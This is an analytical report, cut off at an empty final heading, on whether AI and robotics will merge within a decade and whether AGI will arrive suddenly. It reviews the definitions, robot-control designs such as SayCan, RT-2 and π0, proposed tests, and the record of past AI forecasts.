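# Will AI and robotics merge within a decade, and will artificial general intelligence arrive suddenly?

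## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that normally require human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or recognising a face. Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. The two fields have shared people and ideas for decades, but most of their products have little in common. The best-known AI systems have no body, and a typical factory robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed. Two forecasts often appear together. The first is that AI and robotics will merge within about ten years, so that machines can do most physical work. The second is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work, will arrive suddenly rather than gradually.

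### What Hassabis and Altman forecast

In a television interview in April 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away, which means 2035 at the latest, CBS News reported in *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. He also expected a "breakthrough moment in the next couple of years" in robotics, with demonstrations of humanoid or other robots that start "really doing useful things". But a robot that does something useful in a demonstration is a long way from machines that do most physical work, and Hassabis gave no date for those machines.

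Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published his version two months later in *The Gentle Singularity*. Altman (2025) wrote that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world". He also wrote that "the takeoff has started", takeoff being the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Yet he expected the change to feel gradual. He argued that exponential progress looks vertical to anyone looking ahead and flat to anyone looking back, "but it's one smooth curve". However, the essay also considers what would follow if AI did a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. Few people living through progress that fast would call it gradual, even if it followed a smooth curve.

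So neither man asserted both claims in full. Both run companies that sell AI, and Google DeepMind also works on robots. Critics emphasise these commercial interests. In *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), a writer for Ars Technica said that many of Altman's statements read like "hustles" or "pitches". When Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked Hassabis about the shorter forecasts of Altman and of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, he said that people had watered down the definition of AGI and gave raising money as one reason. A commercial interest is a reason to check a forecast against other evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false, and people who build AI systems see results before outsiders do. Nor does it always make people optimistic. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has founded several robot companies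 and is among the best-known sceptics about fast progress in robotics.

### Why either claim can be true without the other

The merger claim is about what machines can physically do by the mid-2030s. The sudden-arrival claim is about whether AI progresses gradually or abruptly, and it sets no date. AGI could come in 2029 after years of steady, visible improvement, or within a single month in 2060. Hassabis told a summit in Delhi that AGI might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and unfold ten times faster, "in a decade rather than a century", as The New Indian Express reported in *World approaching a 'Threshold Moment' in AI with Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026). Although that would be very fast for an industrial revolution, a decade is too long to count as sudden.

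Each of the two claims can be true or false, which gives four possible futures. In the table, the term AGI covers only cognitive work, the kind a person can do at a desk.

| | AGI arrives suddenly | AGI arrives gradually |
|---|---|---|
| **AI and robotics merge within a decade** | AI takes over AI research, outstrips people at desk work within a year, and then designs robots that factories turn out by the million. By 2036 machines fit kitchens and pick fruit. | Each year robots take on a few more jobs, first in warehouses, then in shops and hospitals, then in homes. AI improves at a steady rate throughout. |
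| **No merger within a decade** | Within a year AI goes from helping accountants and programmers to replacing them. People still clean the hotel rooms, because no robot can do it reliably at the price. | AI takes over office tasks one by one. In 2036 most robots still weld, sort and carry in buildings laid out for them. |

Altman's essay belongs roughly in the upper right cell, and Brooks is closer to the lower right. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that people make outrageously wrong predictions because they jump between the time scales of research and those of deployment. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, similarly distinguish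 three disputes, over what AI will be able to do, how fast society will adopt it and how fast its abilities will grow.

The two claims are logically independent but statistically related, since a sudden leap in AI would make the merger more likely because the same AI could work on robotics. Their logical independence also depends on leaving physical work out of the definition of AGI. If a system must be able to handle a screwdriver to count as AGI, the lower left cell is mostly empty by definition. The only case left in it is a world where AI has the physical skill but there are too few robots to use it.

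### Models, compute and robots

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that stand for a text, an image or a sound, combines them with billions of stored numbers called parameters, and produces numbers that stand for a reply. The parameters are set by training rather than written by hand. In training, a computer gives the model an example, such as a sentence with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the design and the examples, but they often can't tell beforehand which abilities will result; as Hassabis told CBS News, "We don't program that in."

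Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in total operations for a training run and in operations per second for a chip. A general-purpose model is a large model trained mainly on text, code and images, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

A robot has sensors, motors and a controller, which is the computer that drives the motors. The sensors include cameras, gauges that measure the angle of each joint and sometimes instruments that measure force. The robot policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Engineers used to write policies as rules. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) covers policy learning, in which a trained model replaces the rules.

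A learned policy usually controls less than one might think. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), nearly all policies that learn from human demonstrations put out only a position, such as a set of joint angles, between 5 and 50 times a second. A much simpler program, the servo controller, then works out how hard each motor must push, and it does so up to 1,000 times a second. Its rule for each joint is short:

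turning force = P × (target angle − actual angle) + D × (target speed − actual speed)

P and D, called the gains, are fixed numbers that an engineer has tuned for that robot. If the policy sends ten targets a second, the servo can make a hundred corrections before the next target arrives, and the policy does not directly observe any of them. On a second robot with P set twice as high, the same position error produces twice the push. This is one reason a policy that works on one robot can fail on another unless its training allowed for the difference.

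*Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, explains that when a robot puts a wet cup on a shelf, reaching the shelf, holding the cup and noticing that it has begun to slip all depend on the arm, the sensors and the controller as well as on the policy, so a better hand may fix what looks like a failure of learning. The merger claim therefore requires general-purpose robots, not just a clever general-purpose model with a body attached. Such robots can do many different tasks in places they have not seen before, without anyone reprogramming them.

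### How the date of AGI moves with its definition

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and notes that people now use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI. Definitions differ most over how much work they cover and whether any of it is physical.

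The narrowest definitions of AGI cover only cognition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They split cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and test AI systems with tasks adapted from tests that psychologists give people. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The researchers left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors", so a system could score 100% without being able to pick up a cup.

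Even cognition has no clear boundary, though. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten faculties, and propose to rank AI systems on each against a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Their faculty of producing outputs includes motor control, which they define as the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators".

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether physical work counts, and the meaning of "most" depends on how work is measured. Software alone could qualify if desk work makes up more than half the value of all work, but it might well not if work is counted in hours worldwide, including farming, building, cleaning and care.

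The broadest definitions cover all the work people do for a living. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of AI researchers that used two of them. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) meant that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour meant that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

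The 69-year gap is the clearest case of a forecast date changing with the definition, and it is hard to justify, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. They suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or that thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, made them more cautious. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would install the machines, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible. This is an easy mistake to make, and Sarma and colleagues also describe full automation as requiring economic deployment. The gap is good evidence that a date for AGI means little unless one knows the exact question respondents were asked. It gives little reason to expect robots to lag 69 years behind AI that does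 desk work.

Hassabis's forecasts show the same thing. In April 2025 he defined AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities that people have. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that he would add "physical intelligence", and that robotics was still "way off" the level of human athletes. This made the target much harder, but he still gave the same forecast of five to ten years. A few months later he spoke of "2030 plus or minus a year". In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus presents the two answers as a contradiction. They may contradict each other, or Hassabis may have had only cognition in mind the second time. By October 2026 he had shortened his forecast to two or three years, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could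 arrive by 2028* (2026).

Definitions that do include physical skill vary widely in how much they require. According to criteria copied on the Longterm Wiki, a question about general AI on the forecasting website Metaculus requires a system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, and a single success is enough. In *Toward Embodied AGI*, Wang and Sun (2025) require human proficiency at open-ended real-world tasks. The highest level of their five-level scale is performing all tasks without human intervention, and in May 2025 they placed existing robots between levels one and two. No measurement can settle which requirement is right. As *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues, leaving out physical tasks already involves a judgment that mental work matters more.

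### The premises behind the claims

Four premises carry the two claims.

1. There will be enough computing power. Both claims need this. Perrigo notes that AGI will take computing power on a scale that only a few technology giants possess. Robots add a demand of their own, because a policy has to produce its next target within a fraction of a second.
2. Robots will acquire physical skill, enough to handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places with few mistakes. Only the merger claim depends on it, unless one's definition of AGI includes physical work.
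3. Factories will make the robots in large numbers and at a price that employers will pay. This again matters to the merger alone. Altman supposes that people may have to build the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", after which robots could run the mines, trucks and factories that make more robots.
4. AI will speed up AI research. The usual argument for a sudden arrival rests on this premise: better AI writes better AI software, which speeds up the next round, even if the number of chips stays the same. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that AI doing AI research will set the pace of progress "within the next few years".

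If robots stay clumsy or expensive, the merger fails, but AGI may still arrive suddenly in all desk work. If AI turns out to be bad at AI research, the main argument for a sudden arrival fails, but robots can still improve as fast as human engineers can improve them. Altman's essay also links the premises in a loop where robots build chip factories and data centres, which supply the compute for further AI. That loop can't start until robots are skilled and numerous enough, so it can't help build the first million.

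## What would count as a merger of AI and robotics

A merger of AI and robotics could mean at least five things. The least demanding is a robot running a planning program, which first happened more than fifty years ago. A merger could also mean that a language model chooses among skills a robot has already learned, that a single model turns camera images and instructions into movements, or that a general-purpose model controls a robot without any training on robot data. These four are designs, whereas the fifth meaning, that robots do a large share of the world's physical work, is an outcome that any design could produce if it worked well enough.

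### Shakey and SayCan

From 1966 to 1972, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute in California worked on Shakey, a rack of electronics on wheels that a large computer controlled by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes a system with five levels. The lowest was the vehicle, with its camera, range-finder and touch sensors. The second was a set of simple commands such as "roll" and "tilt", and the third was a set of ready-made routines for jobs such as pushing a box. The fourth was a planner called STRIPS, which put these routines in order, and the fifth was a program called PLANEX, which carried out the plan and checked its progress.

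STRIPS worked with statements in formal logic. For each action, it listed the conditions that had to hold beforehand, the facts that the action would make false and the facts that it would make true. Before going through a door, for example, Shakey had to be next to it and the door had to be clear. Afterwards, the program deleted the fact that Shakey was in the old room and added the fact that it was in the new one. Given a goal, STRIPS searched for an action that would achieve it, then for actions that would make that one possible, and so on back to the current situation. If a box turned up in the way, PLANEX looked for another route that fitted the same general plan.

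An AI program was running a real robot, Shakey, by 1972. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), which two of the robot's builders helped write, calls it revolutionary that the robot perceived its world, planned and acted. But its physical abilities were slight. It had no arm. It moved around half a dozen rooms of large blocks, which the team had painted so that the camera could pick out their edges, and it probably covered less than a kilometre in its whole life. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote in *Shakey the robot* that "on a very good day" it could plan and carry out block-pushing over a period of hours. The engineers chose these limits. Their 1966 report called the mechanical problems of limbs and delicate grasping "irrelevant" to the project, but the merger claim now depends on solving them.

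In 2022 researchers at Google gave the planning job to a language model, in a system called SayCan. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, began with the problem that a language model has no information about the room. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. Their robot had a set of short skills, each with a label such as "pick up the sponge", and the system scored every skill before each step:

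score = probability that the skill is the right next step × probability that it would succeed now

The language model supplied the first probability. A separate model, which the researchers trained by trial and error in simulation, estimated the second from the camera image. The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, the system added that skill's label to the text, and the process repeated until "done" scored highest. If someone wants an apple and none is in view, "pick up the apple" scores badly even if it sounds sensible, so the robot goes to look for one.

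Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, the system chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Using a better language model raised both success rates but couldn't improve the arm's skill. When the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers, the system planned all 21 requests correctly but completed only a third of them.

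### How vision-language-action models work

SayCan still needed separate policies to move the arm. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) removed the need for separate policies by taking models that could already answer questions about pictures and training them further on demonstrations that 13 robots had gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen. They kept the original web data in the training mix because models trained on robot data alone generalised less well. The result is a vision-language-action model, a robot policy made from a language-and-image model.

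The method treats movement as a kind of text. The model takes a camera image and an instruction and produces eight whole numbers. One number signals whether the task is over, three give the distance to move the gripper along each axis, three give its rotation, and one sets how far it opens. The researchers divided each range of movement into 256 equal steps, so the model selects a step the way it would select a word. One version first wrote a plan in words, so when asked for a drink, it produced "pick 7up can" and then the numbers 1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127. The arm makes the small movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

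With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as the next-best policies. It could also follow instructions that weren't in its robot data, such as moving a can to a person with glasses. However, Brohan and colleagues found that the web data gave it no new motions. The robot could apply an old movement to a new object, but it couldn't wipe unless someone had demonstrated wiping. It was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on remote computers and produced one to three movements a second, while a version with 5 billion parameters produced about five.

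*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, addresses the speed problem with a model of 3.3 billion parameters. The model takes in two or three camera images, a written command and the robot's current joint angles, and produces the next 50 movements at once. One part of it starts with random numbers and adjusts them in ten rounds until they form a sequence like those in its training data. The whole process takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics chip. The training data included about 10,000 hours of the company's own demonstrations, covering seven types of robot and 68 tasks. With further training, the model could fold laundry.

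Engineers often quote π0's control rate as 50 movements a second. That figure is correct, but most of the robots carry out a chunk of 25 movements, half a second's worth, before the model processes new images. They therefore react to what the cameras see only twice a second, no faster than the largest RT-2. Chunks make motion smooth and quick, but if a cup begins to slip just after one starts, the robot still carries out the remaining movements as planned.

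### A general-purpose model in direct control

A vision-language-action model gets its physical skill from training on robot data. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could control a robot without that training. They allowed no other learned policy between the model and the robot, and no further training of the model for the robot or the task. At each turn, the model receives three camera images, the positions of both grippers and a text record of what it has done so far. It replies with a target position for one or both grippers. Conventional software then checks the target, calculates a path for the joints and moves the arm. The next message to the model includes how far the gripper missed the target.

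Unlike SayCan, this arrangement gives the model no trained skills to choose from, so it has to work out every reach and grasp. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, completed 22.48% of its attempts at 42 simulated tasks, more than any of the 40 specialised policies on the same public leaderboard. This shows that direct control is possible, but the success rate is too low for paid work.

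### Robots that do a large share of physical work

The most demanding kind of merger is economic. It needs a baseline, because machines such as pumps, washing machines and combine harvesters already do most of the physical work that people did in 1850. The sensible comparison is with the physical work people do today, and a simple sum gives the amount that a fleet of robots takes over:

human hours replaced = robots × hours each works × speed relative to a person − hours people spend helping them

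Suppose a thousand robots each work 20 hours a day at half human speed, and people spend 2,000 hours a day freeing, correcting and repairing them. The fleet replaces a net 8,000 hours of human work a day, the same as a thousand people on eight-hour shifts.

By this measure the merger hasn't happened. People still do nearly all the world's cooking, cleaning, nursing and building repair. In the summer of 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that there was no solid demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person with even one task such as washing or getting out of bed. Even a sudden leap in skill wouldn't change the share immediately. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that factories have to make every robot from physical components.

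A 1965 prediction that AI and robotics would merge within a decade was therefore right if a mobile robot controlled by a planning program counts as a merger. If robots must do much of the physical work, the merger still hasn't happened. A forecast for 2036 has the same ambiguity, and nobody can score it unless the forecaster specifies the degree of merger in advance.

### Four proposed tests

Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has proposed that robots should complete 80% of the tasks people assign them in 80% of unfamiliar environments, given only voice or text commands, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a system that can assemble a model Ferrari. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, suggested sending a machine into an ordinary American home to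 make a cup of coffee, where it would have to find the coffee, water, a mug and the coffee maker, and work out how to use them. Brooks's test is a robot that can get around "just about any US home", with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between the furniture.

| Test | Handles objects | Unfamiliar places | Repeated success | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's 80% threshold | Depends on the tasks | Yes | 80% in most places | Ignored |
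| Metaculus's model car | Yes, with precision | Not required | Once is enough | Ignored |
| Wozniak's coffee | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Ignored |
| Brooks's US home | Not required | Yes | Yes, in nearly every home | Separate date for an affordable product |

Wang's threshold is the broadest, but it is weaker than it sounds. A robot could meet it by completing 80% of tasks in 80% of homes and none in the rest, for an overall success rate of 64%. Even a robot that succeeds at 80% of tasks would complete ten in a row only about one time in nine, if failures are independent. The difficulty of the test also depends heavily on who assigns the tasks, since "pick up the red cup" and "change the bed" would each count as one.

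Assembling the model car requires fine handling and a long sequence of correct steps, so the test is hard to pass by luck. But Metaculus allows the robot "appropriate actuators", so a laboratory could build hands specially for this task, film a hundred attempts and submit the one that worked. That would show that a robot can do the task, but not whether a factory could use it.

Wozniak's test is better at exposing a robot that works only in familiar surroundings, because every kitchen is different. But everyone knows the task in advance, so a company could collect recordings from thousands of kitchens and produce a robot that makes excellent coffee but can't load a dishwasher.

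Brooks's test doesn't involve hands, so a robot could pass without lifting anything. But it sets separate earliest dates for a laboratory demonstration (2026), an expensive product (2030) and an affordable one (2035). In the summer of 2026, Brooks said that no laboratory had yet demonstrated the ability, and that the homes in humanoid videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. TechRadar has since reported that a Stanford laboratory had a Unitree robot under Astra's control tidy a kitchen that was new to it. Success in one kitchen doesn't show that a robot could manage in nearly every home, but it is evidence against the idea that robots can only perform on prepared sets.

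### Three hard cases

Robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but people still help them. In Brooks's account, the American robotaxi company Waymo relies on three groups: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who come to shut a door that someone left open. He argues that this is not the self-driving car that companies promised. He contrasts it with his own company's warehouse robots, which have no remote operators, although workers on site can grab and redirect them. Occasional advice is different from driving, because the car's software still controls the wheel and brakes from moment to moment. The staff's hours should be subtracted from the hours of work that the cars replace, but they would cancel out the savings only if there were roughly one helper per car. A robotaxi still falls short of the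 merger claim, because it can do only one job.

A humanoid robot that a person steers through a headset, a setup called teleoperation, can look far more capable than it is. It might fold shirts and stack plates in a house it has never entered, but the operator supplies the perception and judgment. If the operator works eight hours to produce eight hours of housework, the robot has replaced no labour. Teleoperation may still be useful, for instance by keeping people away from radiation, and the recordings can train a policy that later works without an operator. A video that doesn't disclose the operator is not evidence of any degree of merger.

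The painting arm is a harder case. According to the website Understanding Robots, an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm with a set of brushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The results were very good after five iterations. Here a general-purpose model does choose the movements, but it stops for seconds at a time to work out the next one. Such pauses do no harm in painting, but they would if a pan were boiling over. Even when nothing is urgent, a slow robot gets less done. Understanding Robots also reports that Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, took seven minutes to do a task with a block and a covered bowl that a specialised model finished in seven seconds.

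### The definition used from here on

In this report, AI and robotics count as merged once a general-purpose robot can reliably do most common physical tasks at a cost employers would pay.

"Common physical tasks" means the ordinary work in jobs such as cleaning, kitchen work, packing, stocking shelves and simple repairs, and needn't include surgery or rock climbing. "Reliably" means that nobody has to stand by to rescue the robot. The required success rate depends on how much harm a failure does, so it is much higher for lifting a patient than for folding a towel. The cost includes electricity, repairs, breakages and the wages of any remote staff, and has to be adjusted for the robot's speed. If a robot costs $8 an hour in total and works at half a person's pace, the work a person does in an hour costs $16, so an employer who pays $20 an hour might buy the robot but one who pays $10 would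 not.

A good demonstration is not enough to meet this definition, but it doesn't require a large workforce of robots, so the first robots to meet it could arrive years before there are enough of them to do most of the world's physical work. Any design could qualify, whether it is a small vision-language-action model that runs on the robot or a successor to Astra.

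## How forecasts from 1958 to 2025 turned out

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting when thinking machines and household robots would arrive. Many of those dates have passed, so we can check the predictions, which we can't yet do with forecasts for 2036. The record on robots mostly supports sceptics, who often argue that such forecasts have always failed and that the current ones will too. The record on software used to support them as well, but in the last few years forecasts of what AI can do have more often been too slow.

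### The best-known forecasts

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original texts. He concluded that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that people often exaggerate it.

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast in a 1957 talk, which he and Allen Newell published the next year, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics found beautiful. Simon and Newell were franker about the limits of computers than the talk's reputation suggests. They accepted that the work so far had dealt mainly with problems that people can state in numbers and solve by known methods, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020). They contrasted these problems with that of an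 executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who "is searching for words, not numbers".

Some early researchers expected to close that gap quickly because they wrongly thought that the principles behind great chess were behind all intelligence. The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* counts that win as taking 40 years instead of the predicted ten.

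Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found it in a text from 1960, though people usually date it to 1965. In the next sentence, Simon wrote that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that need "flexible manipulation" of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. His date was wrong by decades, but he was right that this kind of physical work would be among the last to be automated.

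The most extravagant quotation may be false. In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, in three to eight years. Minsky denied it at once and later called the quotation "made up". The article also described Shakey, the Stanford robot, hurrying from office to office, although one of the robot's builders said the team never demonstrated anything for the reporter. A more reliable quotation for critics of AI forecasts is Minsky's own written claim in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

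The mathematician I. J. Good forecast a sudden arrival in 1959, arguing that once a machine was good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date for such a machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Both dates were wrong, but his argument wasn't tested, because no machine had become good enough to design a better one.

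The table also includes later forecasts by the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec (who extrapolated from computing power), the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and Tesla chief executive Elon Musk.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late |
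| Simon, 1960, reprinted 1965 | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" | 1980, or 1985 counting from the reprint | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Missed |
| Minsky according to *Life*, 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it |
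| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, and 2030 at the outside | First date missed, second open |
| Moravec, 1999 | Four generations of general-purpose robots, with minds on the scale of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person | 2010, 2020, 2030, 2040 | First two missed, others open |
| Kurzweil, since 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person | 2029 | Open |
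| Gates, 2007 | Robots spread through homes as personal computers did | None | Impossible to score |
| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
| Musk, 2025 | Thousands of Optimus humanoids doing useful work | End of 2025 | Missed |

Whether Gates's forecast came true depends on what counts as a robot. Brooks writes that one company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. If a robot vacuum cleaner counts, Gates was at least partly right, but a machine that only cleans floors is not evidence that AI and robotics have merged. Musk's robotaxi forecast is easier to judge. According to Brooks, Tesla's driverless taxis in mid-2026 still had a person in the car or following right behind it.

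### The 95 predictions of Armstrong and Sotala

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for consistent errors among forecasters, which a list of famous quotations can't reveal. From a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, they kept the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong then reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median date from a group of experts. If a forecast was for only a partial AI, or one far beyond human level, he left the date unchanged. This made the predictions comparable but discarded the forecasters' uncertainty, so that "between 2020 and 2040" and a confident "2030" became the same data point.

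The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of these, 21 expert and 13 non-expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, and that current forecasts looked just like past failures. They found no support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their expected death.

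Four years later, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the comparison of experts with amateurs was based on a misread spreadsheet. The data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Brooks, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

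| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The claim that experts and outsiders give the same dates is therefore wrong, because people working on AGI expected it much sooner than outsiders did. This doesn't show that they were more accurate, since optimists are more likely to choose that career. The forecasts still disagree widely, and a weaker version of the cluster still appears in every group except the outsiders. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a cleaned-up version of the database came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews.

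Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggested a fairly innocent explanation for the cluster. He thought people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a sooner date needs a visible path to the technology and a later one sounds overconfident. Judging by eye from a chart, he also thought the median forecast had moved about a year later every year.

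Since then, the forecast dates have stopped slipping. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when there will be a 50% chance of HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business website, reports their answers as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The 1,580 researchers in the last survey still put full automation of labour at 2098.

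### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight on 1 January 2018, and has reviewed them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and in some, that it would happen "by" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been slightly too optimistic.

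In July 2026 he settled seven more, some as much as 18 months early, which left 19 open. He had said that 2028 was the earliest date for robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks and for delivery robots that carry a parcel from the van into the house. He called both forecasts correct because he saw no real progress towards either kind of robot. He is probably right, but the software is improving quickly, and 18 months is a long way ahead to rule them out. He was also right that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American sales before 2027, since they made up less than 8.5% in 2025.

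Some of his "by" dates did worse. He had expected frequent suborbital tourist flights by 2026, and there are none. He also expected a large city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now thinks this forecast is in grave danger of being wrong.

His record on software is harder to score. He predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. Language models are deep learning, so a strict grader would credit him only for the date.

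The form of the predictions also creates a bias. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event comes in 2029, in 2090 or never, so a forecaster who picks late dates is unlikely to be wrong. Brooks acknowledges this. He now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet expects to mark them "not wrong" when they pass. His scorecard is good evidence that other people's robot dates were too early, but weak evidence about when the robots will arrive.

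Robotaxis show how loosening a forecast's criteria can change whether it counts as correct. In 2018 Brooks predicted that 50 of the 100 biggest American cities wouldn't have taxis that drove with no human help before 2028. In July 2026 he relaxed this to include Waymo's cars, which remote staff sometimes advise. The change made his forecast easier to refute, but it still looks safe, because Waymo operated in five major cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026. He had also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, and he still lists that forecast as open. Waymo has already refuted it, about six years early, if remote help is allowed, but neither forecast has been refuted if it isn't. Brooks uses the category "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but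 depend on hidden human help. The distinction is reasonable, but he should apply it to both taxi forecasts or to neither.

In March 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", which contradicts the merger claim. Unlike his taxi forecasts, this prediction has no threshold, so even in 2036 people may disagree about whether he was right.

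### Forecasts that were too slow

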